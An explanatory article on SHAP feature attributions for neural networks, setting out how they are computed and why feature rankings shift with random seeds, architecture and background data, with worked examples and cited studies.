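# How SHAP feature rankings from deep networks change with architecture and random initialisation

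## How SHAP ranks the inputs of a trained network

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. It divides the difference between a single prediction and the model's average prediction into shares, called SHAP values, one for each input feature. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method, which adapts a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a payout among the players of a cooperative game. SHAP works on any model that turns inputs into a number. Researchers often apply it to deep networks, which pass their inputs through layers of simple units and learn by adjusting the weights on the connections between the units.

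Scientists use SHAP values mainly to rank features. For example, a group trains a network to distinguish two kinds of patient, averages the absolute SHAP values of each protein over the patients, and looks for candidate biomarkers among the highest-ranked proteins. *Interpreting biologically informed neural networks for enhanced proteomic biomarker discovery* used this method for acute kidney injury and COVID-19, taking the 20 highest-ranked proteins from each network. CD14, which earlier research had tied to sepsis, ranked near the top of the kidney list.

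Two equally accurate networks may rank the same inputs differently. Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023), in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, retrained P-NET, a network that predicts from a tumour's mutations whether a prostate cancer has spread, and whose internal units represent genes and biological pathways. They changed only the random numbers from which training starts, keeping the data and layout fixed. All 50 retrained networks predicted about as well as the published one, but in two of the layers the unit that ranked first in the published network ranked only second in the retrained ones. P-NET scores its units with DeepLIFT, an older method on which one version of SHAP builds, so its rankings are closely related to SHAP rankings but not the same. SHAP rankings of inputs can change much more. In networks trained on data from influenza-infected cells,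 Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics*, found that some molecules ranked at the top in one training run and below the median in another.

The problem also occurs outside biology. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared the five highest-ranked features across 190 pairs of retrained networks. The overlap between two lists, counted as shared features divided by all distinct features on either list, was 0.38. Lists that share three features score 0.43 and lists that share two score 0.25, so a typical pair agreed on two or three.

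### Dividing one prediction among the features

Suppose a model $f$ has $d$ input features, and $x$ is the row of data whose prediction needs explaining. A coalition $S$ is any subset of the features, treated as present while the others count as absent. Write $v(S)$ for the value of the coalition, meaning the model's prediction when only the features in $S$ are available. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

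$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is the change in the prediction when feature $i$ joins the coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. A feature's SHAP value is therefore the average change it makes to the prediction when the features are added one at a time, taken over all orderings.

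A trained network cannot run with some of its inputs missing, so somebody has to decide what "absent" means. The usual device is a background dataset: a collection of rows, commonly drawn from the training data, whose values stand in for the absent features. In the notation of Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, lightly adapted, a background dataset with rows $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(K)}$ gives

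$$v(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S,\, z^{(k)}_{\text{rest}}\bigr).$$

The software keeps the explained row's own values for the features in $S$, copies the remaining values from a background row, runs the model on this hybrid, and averages the results over the background rows. When $S$ is empty the result is simply the model's average prediction over the background dataset. When $S$ contains everything it is $f(x)$. Adding up the moves along any ordering leads from one to the other, which gives the accounting rule that every set of SHAP values must obey:

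$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - v(\varnothing).$$

Lundberg and Lee define a coalition's value slightly differently, as the expected prediction given the known features, so the absent features take values that are plausible alongside the known ones. They reach the simpler filling-in rule by assuming that the features are independent. Correlated genes or proteins violate that assumption, so some of the hybrid rows won't resemble any real patient.

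Lundberg and Lee prove that this formula is the only additive way to divide up the prediction that has three properties. The shares must add up to the prediction, an absent feature must receive nothing, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every coalition. The proof assumes a fixed model and a fixed treatment of absent features, so it guarantees a unique set of shares for each model but not that different models will agree.

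A small case can be worked out by hand. Let the model be $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + x_1x_2$, the row to explain be $(1,1)$, and the background dataset be the single row $(0,0)$.

| Features present | Row fed to the model | Coalition value |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| $x_1$ | (1, 0) | 2 |
| $x_2$ | (0, 1) | 0 |
| both | (1, 1) | 3 |

Two features can arrive in two orders. If $x_1$ comes first it lifts the prediction from 0 to 2, and $x_2$ then adds 1. If $x_2$ comes first it adds nothing, and $x_1$ adds 3. The averages are

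$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 + 3) = 2.5, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0) = 0.5,$$

and they sum to 3, the prediction minus the average prediction of 0. The term $2x_1$ has gone entirely to $x_1$. The product $x_1x_2$ is worth 1 here and neither feature can produce it alone, so the two split it evenly.

If the background row changes to $(0,1)$, feature $x_2$ has the value 1 whether it is present or absent. Its SHAP value therefore drops to 0 and $x_1$ gets the full 3, even though the model and the explained row are the same. Hwang and colleagues therefore treat the background as part of the definition of a SHAP value, and a reader of a ranking needs to know which background rows were used. The number of rows also affects how stable the result is.

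### Approximating the values for a real network

With $d$ features, the formula uses $2^{d-1}$ coalitions for each one. Twenty features have about a million coalitions in total, so with 100 background rows, explaining one row exactly takes more than 100 million runs of the model. For 1,000 genes, the number of coalitions has 302 digits. Nobody computes exact values this way for a general network. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) divides the shortcuts into those that use only the model's inputs and outputs and those that also use its internal structure. KernelSHAP is an example of the first type and DeepSHAP of the second, and both come from Lundberg and Lee's original paper.

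KernelSHAP turns the problem into a regression. It evaluates the model on a selection of coalitions, and then fits a linear equation that predicts each coalition's value from the features it contains. The fitted coefficients are the SHAP values, provided that each coalition $S$ has the weight

$$w(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

With four features, a coalition of one or three gets a weight of 0.25 and a coalition of two gets 0.125, so nearly empty and nearly full coalitions each count more in the fit. The empty and complete coalitions have infinite weight, which forces the equation to match both exactly and therefore satisfy the accounting rule. In the worked example, the other two coalitions have equal weight. The regression minimises $(2-\phi_1)^2 + (0-\phi_2)^2$ subject to $\phi_1+\phi_2=3$, which again gives $\phi_1=2.5$ and $\phi_2=0.5$.

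The regression saves computation by using only a sample of the coalitions. Hwang and colleagues allowed at most 1,024 coalitions and 100 background rows, a background size common in the SHAP software's own tutorials. On a credit dataset with 16 features, 1,024 is under 2% of the possible coalitions. Even with sampling, explaining 9,000 rows of another credit dataset, with only ten features, took about a day on one graphics processor. Sampling also means that a second calculation on the same network can return somewhat different values. This estimator noise is separate from any variation caused by retraining.

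DeepSHAP avoids most of these repeated runs by using the network's internal structure. It builds on DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's output on the explained row with its output on a reference row. The reference comes from the background dataset, as *Explainable multi-task learning for multi-modality biological data analysis* explains for its own use of DeepSHAP. For each unit, the method computes a multiplier, which is the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. It then multiplies these backwards through the layers, from the prediction to the input features, much as the chain rule combines slopes. DeepSHAP derives each multiplier from the SHAP values of one small component, which are easy to calculate when the component is linear or has a single input. Biologists commonly use DeepSHAP through the DeepExplainer tool in the SHAP software package.

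The backward pass is faster than the exact calculation but can be less accurate. Suppose a network has one unit, whose output is $2x_1 + x_2 - 2$ when that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. On the background row $(0,0)$, the sum is −2 and the output is 0. On the row $(1,1)$, both are 1. The output rises by 1 and the sum by 3, so the multiplier is one third. Feature $x_1$ contributes 2 of the 3 and gets 0.67, while $x_2$ gets 0.33. The exact formula gives each feature 0.5, because neither can raise the output above 0 alone. DeepSHAP's values add up to the correct total, but they rank $x_1$ ahead of $x_2$ where the exact values tie. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that such errors arise because the method composes linear approximations of nonlinear parts.

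### From shares to a ranking

Everything so far concerns one row. A ranking needs one number per feature for the whole dataset, and the standard choice is global importance, the average absolute SHAP value over $n$ rows:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n} \bigl|\phi_j(x^{(r)})\bigr|.$$

The ranking uses absolute values because signed SHAP values can cancel when averaged across rows. In the worked example, a second row, $(-1,1)$, has a prediction of −3 and SHAP values of −2.5 and −0.5. Each feature's signed values average to zero over the two rows, so both features look useless. The absolute values average 2.5 and 0.5, so $x_1$ ranks first. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) also ranks genes by mean absolute SHAP value in an experiment on which genes determine a cancer's response to a drug.

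Ranking features by their mean absolute SHAP value discards information. The ranking no longer shows whether a high level of a protein pushes the prediction up or down. A feature with a SHAP value of 10 in one patient out of 100, and 0 in the rest, ties with a feature worth 0.1 in every patient, though a clinician would regard the two very differently. The ranking also doesn't show how far apart features are. The fourth and fifth features may have almost the same global importance, so a trivial change in either is enough to swap them, while a change of the same size would not displace a clear leader.

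### What varies when a network is trained again

Training starts from random initial weights and improves them in small steps. Each step usually uses a batch of training rows, and the batches come in random order. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. A seed, the number that starts a random-number generator, fixes each of these random choices. Not every study has all three sources of randomness. Claborne and colleagues, for instance, had so few samples that they used all of them at every step, so they had no batch order to vary.

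Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, varied the three sources of randomness one at a time, training 100 networks for each. When only the initial weights changed, networks with two hidden layers recognised handwritten digits with a mean accuracy of 95.4% and a standard deviation of 0.6 points (at the smallest batch size). Larger networks classifying pictures of clothing had a mean of 93.0% and a standard deviation of 0.2 points. A reader who saw only these accuracies would hardly notice that the networks were different. Accuracy varied more on spoken letters, with a mean of 86.2% and a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

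A network's architecture is the number and size of its layers and the way its parts connect. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Using model explanations to guide deep learning models towards consistent explanations*, used two hidden layers of 40 and 15 units for a small breast cancer dataset. For hospital records that unfold over time, they needed a recurrent component, which carries information from one time step to the next, followed by four further layers. In networks that combine several kinds of molecular data, the designer also decides whether to average the outputs of the separate branches or join them end to end. Designers often have defensible reasons for choosing an architecture, but nobody has a reason to prefer one random seed to another. So, as Esser-Skala and Fortelny argue, if a network retrained from a different seed predicts equally well, its scores are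 as plausible as those from the original.

"Equally well" needs a definition. Let $F$ be the family of models under consideration, $L(f)$ the error of model $f$ on data held back from training, and $L^*$ the lowest error in the family. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the near-optimal set, also called the Rashomon set, is

$$R_\varepsilon = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L^* + \varepsilon \,\}.$$

If the best network classifies 88% of cases correctly and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is one percentage point, every network that reaches 87% belongs to the set. The full set cannot be listed for neural networks, because their weights can vary continuously. Apicella and colleagues therefore train a pool of networks and keep those within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the pool, with $\varepsilon$ ranging from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. Such a pool contains only networks that one training procedure produces.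 The tolerance is a matter of judgement, so a study should state it.

Simpler models depend less on the random seed. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, points out that logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights has a single best solution for given data and a given penalty strength. Retraining it returns the same model, and its SHAP values involve no sampling, so the ranking does not change. It still has a near-optimal set because the analyst can choose another penalty. Mean accuracy differed by 0.21 percentage points between strong and weak penalties, yet the gene HMGCS2 was among the 50 most important in 73 of 100 splits of the data for the strongly penalised models and in none for the weakly penalised ones. Deep networks also require the analyst to make such choices, and even then a single best solution is not guaranteed.

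SHAP takes a trained model, a row and a background dataset, and returns SHAP values for that model, so a different network may have different values. Two networks with different weights have identical SHAP values if they compute the same function, because the formula uses only the model's outputs. Networks that are merely similar in accuracy can have different SHAP values. For example, suppose that $f = 2x_1 + x_1x_2$ and $g = 2x_2 + x_1x_2$, and that the data contain only the rows $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The two models make the same prediction on every row, so they have the same accuracy on these data. With $(0,0)$ as background, the SHAP values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ for $(1,1)$ are 2.5 and 0.5 under $f$, but 0.5 and 2.5 under $g$. The rankings are opposite, and each is correct for its model. For real networks, Watson and colleagues report that on many tasks a further model can easily learn to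 tell, from the explanations alone, which of several otherwise identical networks produced them.

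## Deciding what the ranking should describe

A change of ranking after retraining may be an error, a finding or expected, depending on what the analyst wants the ranking to describe. In *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021) distinguish three things an explanation can describe: one trained model, the learner (all the models that a training procedure could produce, each with its probability), and the real-world process that generated the data. They drew this distinction for two older explanation methods. In *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Golchian and Wright (2025) extended it to global importance.

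Write $I_j(f)$ for the global importance of feature $j$ in model $f$. Let $\hat f$ be a trained network and $f_0$ the true relation, meaning the average outcome for every combination of feature values. The three quantities are then

$$I_j(\hat f), \qquad \mathbb{E}\bigl[I_j(\hat f)\bigr], \qquad I_j(f_0),$$

where the average in the middle runs over the networks that the procedure could produce.

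An auditor wants $I_j(\hat f)$. Suppose a hospital uses a network to flag patients at risk and has to show which measurements that network relies on. Retraining produces a different network, so a different ranking is to be expected. The old ranking is still right about the old network, but the hospital needs a new audit if it switches. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* that an auditor may even care how a model behaves on combinations of features that never occur in reality.

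Someone comparing training methods, such as training with and without dropout, wants to know which features each method tends to use. A single network is one draw from many, and the differences between draws are part of the result. Golchian and Wright estimate average importance by refitting the model several times on resampled data, and they compute a confidence interval from the spread between refits. Because the resampled training sets overlap, the usual formula makes the interval too narrow, so they add a correction equal to the ratio of test rows to training rows. With 15 refits and an 80/20 split, the correction makes the interval about 2.2 times as wide. A study that changes only the seed shows what the procedure does with just one dataset.

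A group choosing proteins for the laboratory wants $I_j(f_0)$. The relation between proteins and disease does not change with the seed, so if two networks put a pair of proteins in opposite orders, at least one of them is wrong about the world. For this group a changed ranking is a warning. Golchian and Wright split the expected error into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(I_j(\hat f) - I_j(f_0)\bigr)^2\Bigr] = \Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[I_j(\hat f)\bigr] - I_j(f_0)\Bigr)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\bigl[I_j(\hat f)\bigr].$$

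Retraining reveals the variance but not the bias, which is the gap between what the procedure tends to produce and the truth. A researcher can therefore conclude more from disagreement between networks than from agreement. Treating the average network as the truth requires assuming that the bias is zero, which Freiesleben and colleagues call a strong and untestable assumption.

### Why a ranking has to depend on the weights

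Stability alone doesn't make a ranking useful. An alphabetical list of proteins would stay the same however often the network was retrained, because it doesn't depend on the network. Saliency maps are meant to mark the pixels that mattered to an image classifier's prediction, but *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some popular methods produce maps that barely depend on the network.

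The test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and compares the maps before and after. In one version, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers cumulatively, from the output back to the input. This took 17 stages for Inception v3, a large network that classifies photographs. In the other version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the rest. They measured similarity partly by rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps order the pixels identically and near 0 when the orders are unrelated.

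Adebayo and colleagues found that maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random, while plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test. For a network that estimated children's bone age from X-rays, Guided Backpropagation gave virtually the same map whether the network was trained or random. A random network has learned nothing about bones, so such a map can't show what the trained network has learned or help anyone find a fault in it. Adebayo and colleagues compare these maps to the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a model.

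In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to memorise shuffled labels. The networks scored above 95% on the training data but no better than chance on new data. If training on shuffled diagnoses leaves a map unchanged, the map explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

Integrated Gradients, like DeepLIFT, compares an input with a reference. When signs were kept, its rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Much of the original map remained when absolute values were used, because the method multiplies by the input, so a blank pixel scores zero whatever the weights are. This matters for SHAP rankings because global importance also discards signs. In a linear model with independent features, a SHAP value is the feature's weight times its distance from the background average, so a feature that varies widely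 can rank high even with random weights. Putting the features on a common scale reduces this effect, and a ranking from an untrained copy of the network shows how much of it remains.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test SHAP, but *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) tested a version built on DeepLIFT and found that its maps changed when the weights were scrambled. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's outcome depends on the images. Guided Backpropagation also passed on images with two objects, where the training task determines which object matters. Failing the test on one set of images is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed.

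Scrambling also differs from retraining in that a scrambled network can no longer predict, while a retrained one may predict as well as before. A SHAP ranking should change after scrambling, but whether it should change after retraining depends on which of the three quantities the analyst wants.

### Whether to credit features that the network ignores

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* traces a related choice to how SHAP treats absent features. Interventional SHAP values use the filling-in rule, and observational ones use the expected prediction given the known features.

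The two definitions separate when features are correlated. Take a network that computes $f = x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation 0.9, and the row to explain is $(1,1)$. The interventional values are 1 and 0. Under the observational definition, knowing only $x_2 = 1$ already raises the expected prediction to 0.9, so

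$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl(1 + (1 - 0.9)\bigr) = 0.55, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.9 + 0) = 0.45.$$

Now suppose retraining produces $g = x_2$, which predicts almost as well. The interventional values swap to 0 and 1, and the observational ones to 0.45 and 0.55. Each feature's observational value differs by only 0.1 between the two networks, compared with 1 for its interventional value, but the ranking still reverses. Observational values are "true to the data" only in that they account for the correlations, and they still describe one trained model.

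A linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years in health survey data from 25,535 people. The interventional SHAP values gave body mass index no credit, while the observational ones gave it some because it correlates with the features the model used. That credit would mislead an auditor who wants to know what enters the calculation, though it could also help the auditor detect a sensitive trait that the model picks up through other features.

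*True to the Model or True to the Data?* recommends choosing according to purpose and gives an experiment for each purpose. The first involves hypothetical applicants who were refused a bank loan. For each applicant, the experimenters ranked the features by SHAP value and changed as many as ten of them, one after another, to the dataset average. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking, as expected, because changing a feature that the model ignores doesn't change the prediction.

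The second experiment used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. The model was a lasso, a linear regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Here the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. The paper argues that when choosing genes to test further, credit should be spread over all the correlated genes that carry information, because many different models may represent the same biology equally well.

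### Importance defined without a trained model

Both kinds of SHAP value start from a model that somebody has trained. Williamson and Feng (2020), in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values*, define a quantity that does not. Let $V^*(S)$ be the best predictive performance that any model could achieve in the whole population using only the features in $S$. The measure of performance might be the share of variance explained, or the area under the ROC curve (how reliably a model scores a patient who dies above one who survives). The importance of feature $j$ is

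$$\psi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[V^*(S \cup \{j\}) - V^*(S)\bigr].$$

The formula uses the same weights as SHAP but divides up predictive performance instead of a prediction. If $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ and either one predicts the outcome perfectly, each gets half the credit, whichever one a network uses. The definition does not depend on the architecture or the seed, so retraining can change the estimate but not the target.

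Estimating population importance means training a separate model for each of many subsets of features. Williamson and Feng did this for 4,000 intensive-care records with 37 features, predicting death in hospital, once with boosted trees and once with small ensembles of neural networks. They compared the tree and network rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of feature pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. Tau was 0.71 for population importance and 0.37 for mean absolute SHAP values, which means that about one pair in seven was in opposite orders under population importance and nearly one in three under SHAP. Training models for 119 subsets took two hours, while KernelSHAP took about 20 hours.

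These figures show the effect of changing the type of model, which is a bigger change than a new seed. Some of the extra agreement may also come from pooling so many fitted models. The confidence intervals were wide, so the order of many features was uncertain even in the steadier ranking.

The theory behind those intervals may not cover deep networks. It requires the fitted model's error to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$ as the number of samples $n$ grows, a rate at which 16 times as much data halves the error. In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) doubt that large neural networks meet this condition, because their error typically shrinks more slowly than $n^{-1/(d+2)}$ with $d$ features. With ten features, halving the error would take more than 4,000 times as much data, unless the data have a simpler underlying structure. Williamson and Feng's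 simulations offer some reassurance, because the intervals approached their nominal coverage as samples increased, even with boosted trees, which may not meet the condition either.

Population importance still describes prediction, and Williamson and Feng warn against interpreting it causally. A protein whose level rises because of a disease may predict the disease very well but be useless as a drug target.

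### Whether instability is a fault of SHAP

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility* that SHAP works correctly and that the problem is relying on a single model. They prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear. They say this is not a criticism of SHAP, which correctly computes each model's Shapley values. This defence assumes that the ranking is meant to describe $I_j(\hat f)$.

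Their example is a lender whose model uses income and debt-to-income ratio, two strongly correlated features. Over 20 retrainings, income may rank first by SHAP value about half the time, and they call a compliance report based on one such ranking a coin flip. But if the lender explains the model it used, the explanation can be correct for that model. Chance had its effect earlier, on which model the lender ended up with. Averaging over 20 models would give a steadier ranking, but it would include 19 models that weren't used in the decision.

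The opposing view is that a method meant to find the drivers of a disease has failed if its answer depends on the seed. This view assumes that the target is $I_j(f_0)$. Paillard and colleagues treat variation between seeds as a form of error, and note that importances which vary between models are less useful for deciding which drug targets to test in the laboratory. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) treats stability as a precondition for reliability. In its large comparison of methods, interpretations were often less stable than predictions, and a model's accuracy was not associated with the stability of its interpretation, so high accuracy does not answer the objection.

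Each side is right about its own target, but the leukaemia experiment suggests that both the explanation method and the model can cause a ranking to miss drivers. With the same lasso model, switching from interventional to observational SHAP values recovered more of the true genes. Keeping interventional values but replacing the lasso with an elastic net, which spreads weight over correlated genes, also recovered more. The elastic net took seconds to fit, whereas the observational calculation took six hours.

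In most biomarker studies, the quantity of interest is $I_j(f_0)$, but a SHAP ranking from one network gives $I_j(\hat f)$. Even if the SHAP values are exactly right for that network, they may give the wrong list of proteins to test in the laboratory.

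## Separating noise in the SHAP calculation from differences between networks

When a retrained network produces a different ranking, part of the change may be noise from the SHAP calculation. Two sets of runs separate this noise from the variation caused by retraining.

1. Keep one trained network and one set of rows to explain. Repeat the SHAP calculation at least five times, each time with a new explainer seed, so that the software draws new background rows and new coalitions. The spread of the results is the estimator noise.
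2. Keep the background rows, the explained rows and the SHAP settings. Retrain the network from new seeds and calculate SHAP values once for each network. The spread is now mainly retraining variation.

The second set of runs relies on the explainer seed to fix the calculation. Explaining the same network twice with the same seed tests this, because the values should match to the last digit. Hwang and colleagues warn that the seed does not control all the randomness in KernelSHAP's coalition sampling, in which case some estimator noise also enters the second set of runs.

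Many stability checks change both seeds at once and report a single spread. Let $D$ be the gap between two features' global importance. Its variance over such runs is

$$\mathrm{Var}(D) = \mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[D \mid \text{network}]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(D \mid \text{network})\bigr],$$

where the first term is retraining variation and the second is estimator noise. Suppose the gap has a standard deviation of 0.05 when both seeds change and 0.03 when the network stays fixed. If the noise is similar for every network, retraining contributes $\sqrt{0.05^2 - 0.03^2} = 0.04$. Estimator noise then makes up 36% of the variance, and a larger background or more coalitions would reduce it. Neither would reduce the other 64%.

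How far apart two proteins are in importance also matters. If they differ by 0.02 and the noise in the SHAP calculation on one network is 0.03, a single calculation can't establish their order even for that network, so it is too early to ask whether retraining changes it.

### The dual-seed protocol on four datasets

Hwang and colleagues call this design a dual-seed protocol. They applied it to five kinds of model, two of which are neural networks. One is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network of fully connected layers. The other is FT-Transformer, which adapts the attention mechanism of language models to the columns of a table. In the main experiments, each calculation used 100 background rows. Five runs give ten pairs for every explained row. The last column below shows how often a prediction's top three features differed between two runs on the same FT-Transformer with randomly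 drawn backgrounds.

| Dataset | Features | Training rows | Rows explained | Top three differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 790 | 198 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 313 | 79 | 30% |
| ACS Income | 8 | 36,768 | 9,192 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 36,000 | 9,000 | 49% |

On the two smaller datasets, most of these changes were in second or third place. The leading feature differed in 4.4% of comparisons on German Credit and 5.9% on Diabetes. On Give Me Some Credit it differed in 42.9%, and for 67.7% of applicants the five runs did not all have the same leading feature. In a separate test on Diabetes, the leading feature differed in 9.0% of comparisons for the MLP and 7.1% for FT-Transformer.

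For one German Credit applicant, the network gave a 94% probability of bad credit risk, but no two of the five SHAP explanations had the same top three features. The number of existing credits ranked second in one run and eleventh in another. This applicant was an extreme case; for the median applicant, three features stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

SHAP noise can be worse when a dataset has many features. On a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features and 420 patients, the MLP's leading feature differed in 37.9% of comparisons and FT-Transformer's in 36.0%. KernelSHAP used only 1,024 coalitions, and a software setting limited each explanation to ten features with non-zero values. Only about a third of the features kept in either of two runs on the same network were kept in both. Similar instability is likely in a gene-expression study with thousands of inputs and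 a similar number of coalitions.

Raw disagreement rates are hard to judge without a reference, so Hwang and colleagues calculated how much random explanations would disagree. For rankings they used the Mallows model, which scatters rankings $\pi$ around a central one, $\pi_0$, with probability

$$P(\pi) \propto q^{\,d(\pi,\pi_0)},$$

where $d$ counts the feature pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. With $q = 0.4$, each further reversed pair makes a ranking 0.4 times as likely. They tried values of $q$ from 0.3 to 0.5, simulated 20,000 pairs of rankings for each, and took the lowest average disagreement as the threshold. For the top three features this threshold lies below the smallest possible change, which is the replacement of one feature. Every change therefore counts as exceeding it, and the percentages in the table are simply the rates at which the top three changed.

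Their reference for the sizes of SHAP values is much more lenient. It spreads a fixed total of 0.4 at random over the features, with most of it going to the top third. For ten features, the lowest threshold in their formula is a distance of about 0.125 between two lists of values. On Give Me Some Credit, using 100 random background rows instead of the full training data typically moved the values by only 0.006 to 0.010. Unsurprisingly, the share of comparisons above the size threshold rounded to zero on all four datasets. Small changes in SHAP values therefore do not show that a paper's ranking is steady.

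Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally caused more disagreement than the explainer on German Credit and Diabetes, with exceptions for some models. The explainer caused more on ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit. They present this comparison as plotted distributions and do not claim that dataset size is the cause. Dataset size is a plausible cause because more training data makes retrained networks differ less, while a background of 100 rows stays equally noisy. Overlap between backgrounds explains little of the pattern. Two draws of 100 rows from 313 share about 32 rows on average, which lowers the noise by only about 17% compared with draws from a very large dataset.

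### A control on breast cancer data

Caraker and colleagues ran a similar control on a breast cancer dataset with 569 samples and 30 features, which form 435 pairs. They trained one MLP and calculated its KernelSHAP ranking 20 times, each time with different background rows. For comparison, they trained 20 MLPs from different seeds. They counted a pair as unstable if more than 10% of runs (at least three of 20) ranked its two features in the less common order.

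| What varied | Unstable pairs | Average share of runs in the less common order |
|---|---|---|
| Background of 50 rows, one MLP | 47 (11%) | 3% |
| Background of 200 rows, one MLP | 18 (4%) | 2% |
| 20 retrained MLPs | 380 (87%) | 28% |

One pair of features, the largest perimeter and the largest area measured among a patient's cell nuclei, has a correlation of 0.98. Redrawing the background never reversed their order in the SHAP ranking, but retraining put them in the less common order in 40% of networks.

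The 87% does not measure the effect of the seed alone because, as Caraker and colleagues note, each seed in their experiments also produced a different split into training and test data. The networks were therefore trained on different patients, and the SHAP values were calculated for different patients too. The effect of the split was measured for boosted trees, where 162 pairs were unstable with new splits and 102 with the same training and test data. Caraker and colleagues attribute the difference to the changing test set, but the second experiment also held the training rows fixed, so the comparison does not separate the effects of changing the training and test data.

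There is no matching correction for the MLPs. If they behaved like the trees, the 87% would fall to about 55%, which is still five times the 11% from the noise control. This is only an illustration, since networks have sources of randomness that trees lack. It looks safe to conclude that retraining matters more than estimator noise on this dataset, but the often-quoted ratio of eight to one looks unreliable, as does 87% as an estimate of the effect of changing only the seed. A cleaner experiment would keep the split and the background fixed and change only the network's seed. It would also repeat the noise control on several networks, because one MLP may happen to have unusually clear gaps between its features.

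### Whether averaging over patients cancels the noise

The two studies seem to disagree about which source of variation matters more. One possible reason is that Hwang and colleagues scored single predictions, while Caraker and colleagues ranked features by global importance, which averages over many samples. If estimator noise is independent between patients, averaging over 100 patients cuts it to about a tenth.

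This holds for coalition noise if the software draws new coalitions for each patient. Background noise behaves differently. For a given set of coalitions, a SHAP value is the average of the values that each background row would give on its own:

$$\phi_j(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \phi_j\bigl(x; z^{(k)}\bigr).$$

All the explained patients share the same $K$ rows, so an unrepresentative draw affects them together. Take a linear model that gives feature $j$ a positive weight $w$, so that the SHAP value is $w(x_j - m)$, with $m$ the background average. If one draw raises $m$ by a small amount $\delta$, every patient's SHAP value falls by $w\delta$. In absolute terms, patients above the average move closer to zero and patients below it move further away. With a share $p$ of patients above the average, global importance changes by

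$$w\delta\,(1 - 2p).$$

The shifts cancel when half the patients are above and half are below. A laboratory measurement with a long upper tail might have only 30% above and 70% below, and then 40% of the shift remains no matter how many patients the study averages over.

An older experiment shows this kind of noise in a real network. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, trained one network on intensive-care records to predict death in hospital from 21 measurements. They explained it with DeepExplainer, redrawing the background data 100 times at each of several sizes. They ranked the measurements over 13,476 patients, but the ranking still changed from draw to draw. They scored agreement between rankings with a measure borrowed from machine translation, which is 1 when every feature keeps the same neighbours in the same order. The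 average score was 0.43 with 100 background rows and 0.64 with 1,000. The ranking was least stable in the middle and most stable at the bottom.

Caraker and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that global rankings should be at least as steady as rankings for single patients. They reason that averaging reduces the variance of the importance scores and leaves the gap between features unchanged. But averaging can change the gap. Suppose one feature has an importance of 1 for half the patients and 0 for the rest, and a second feature has the reverse. The order is clear for every patient, but the two features tie globally, so even slight noise can determine which ranks first.

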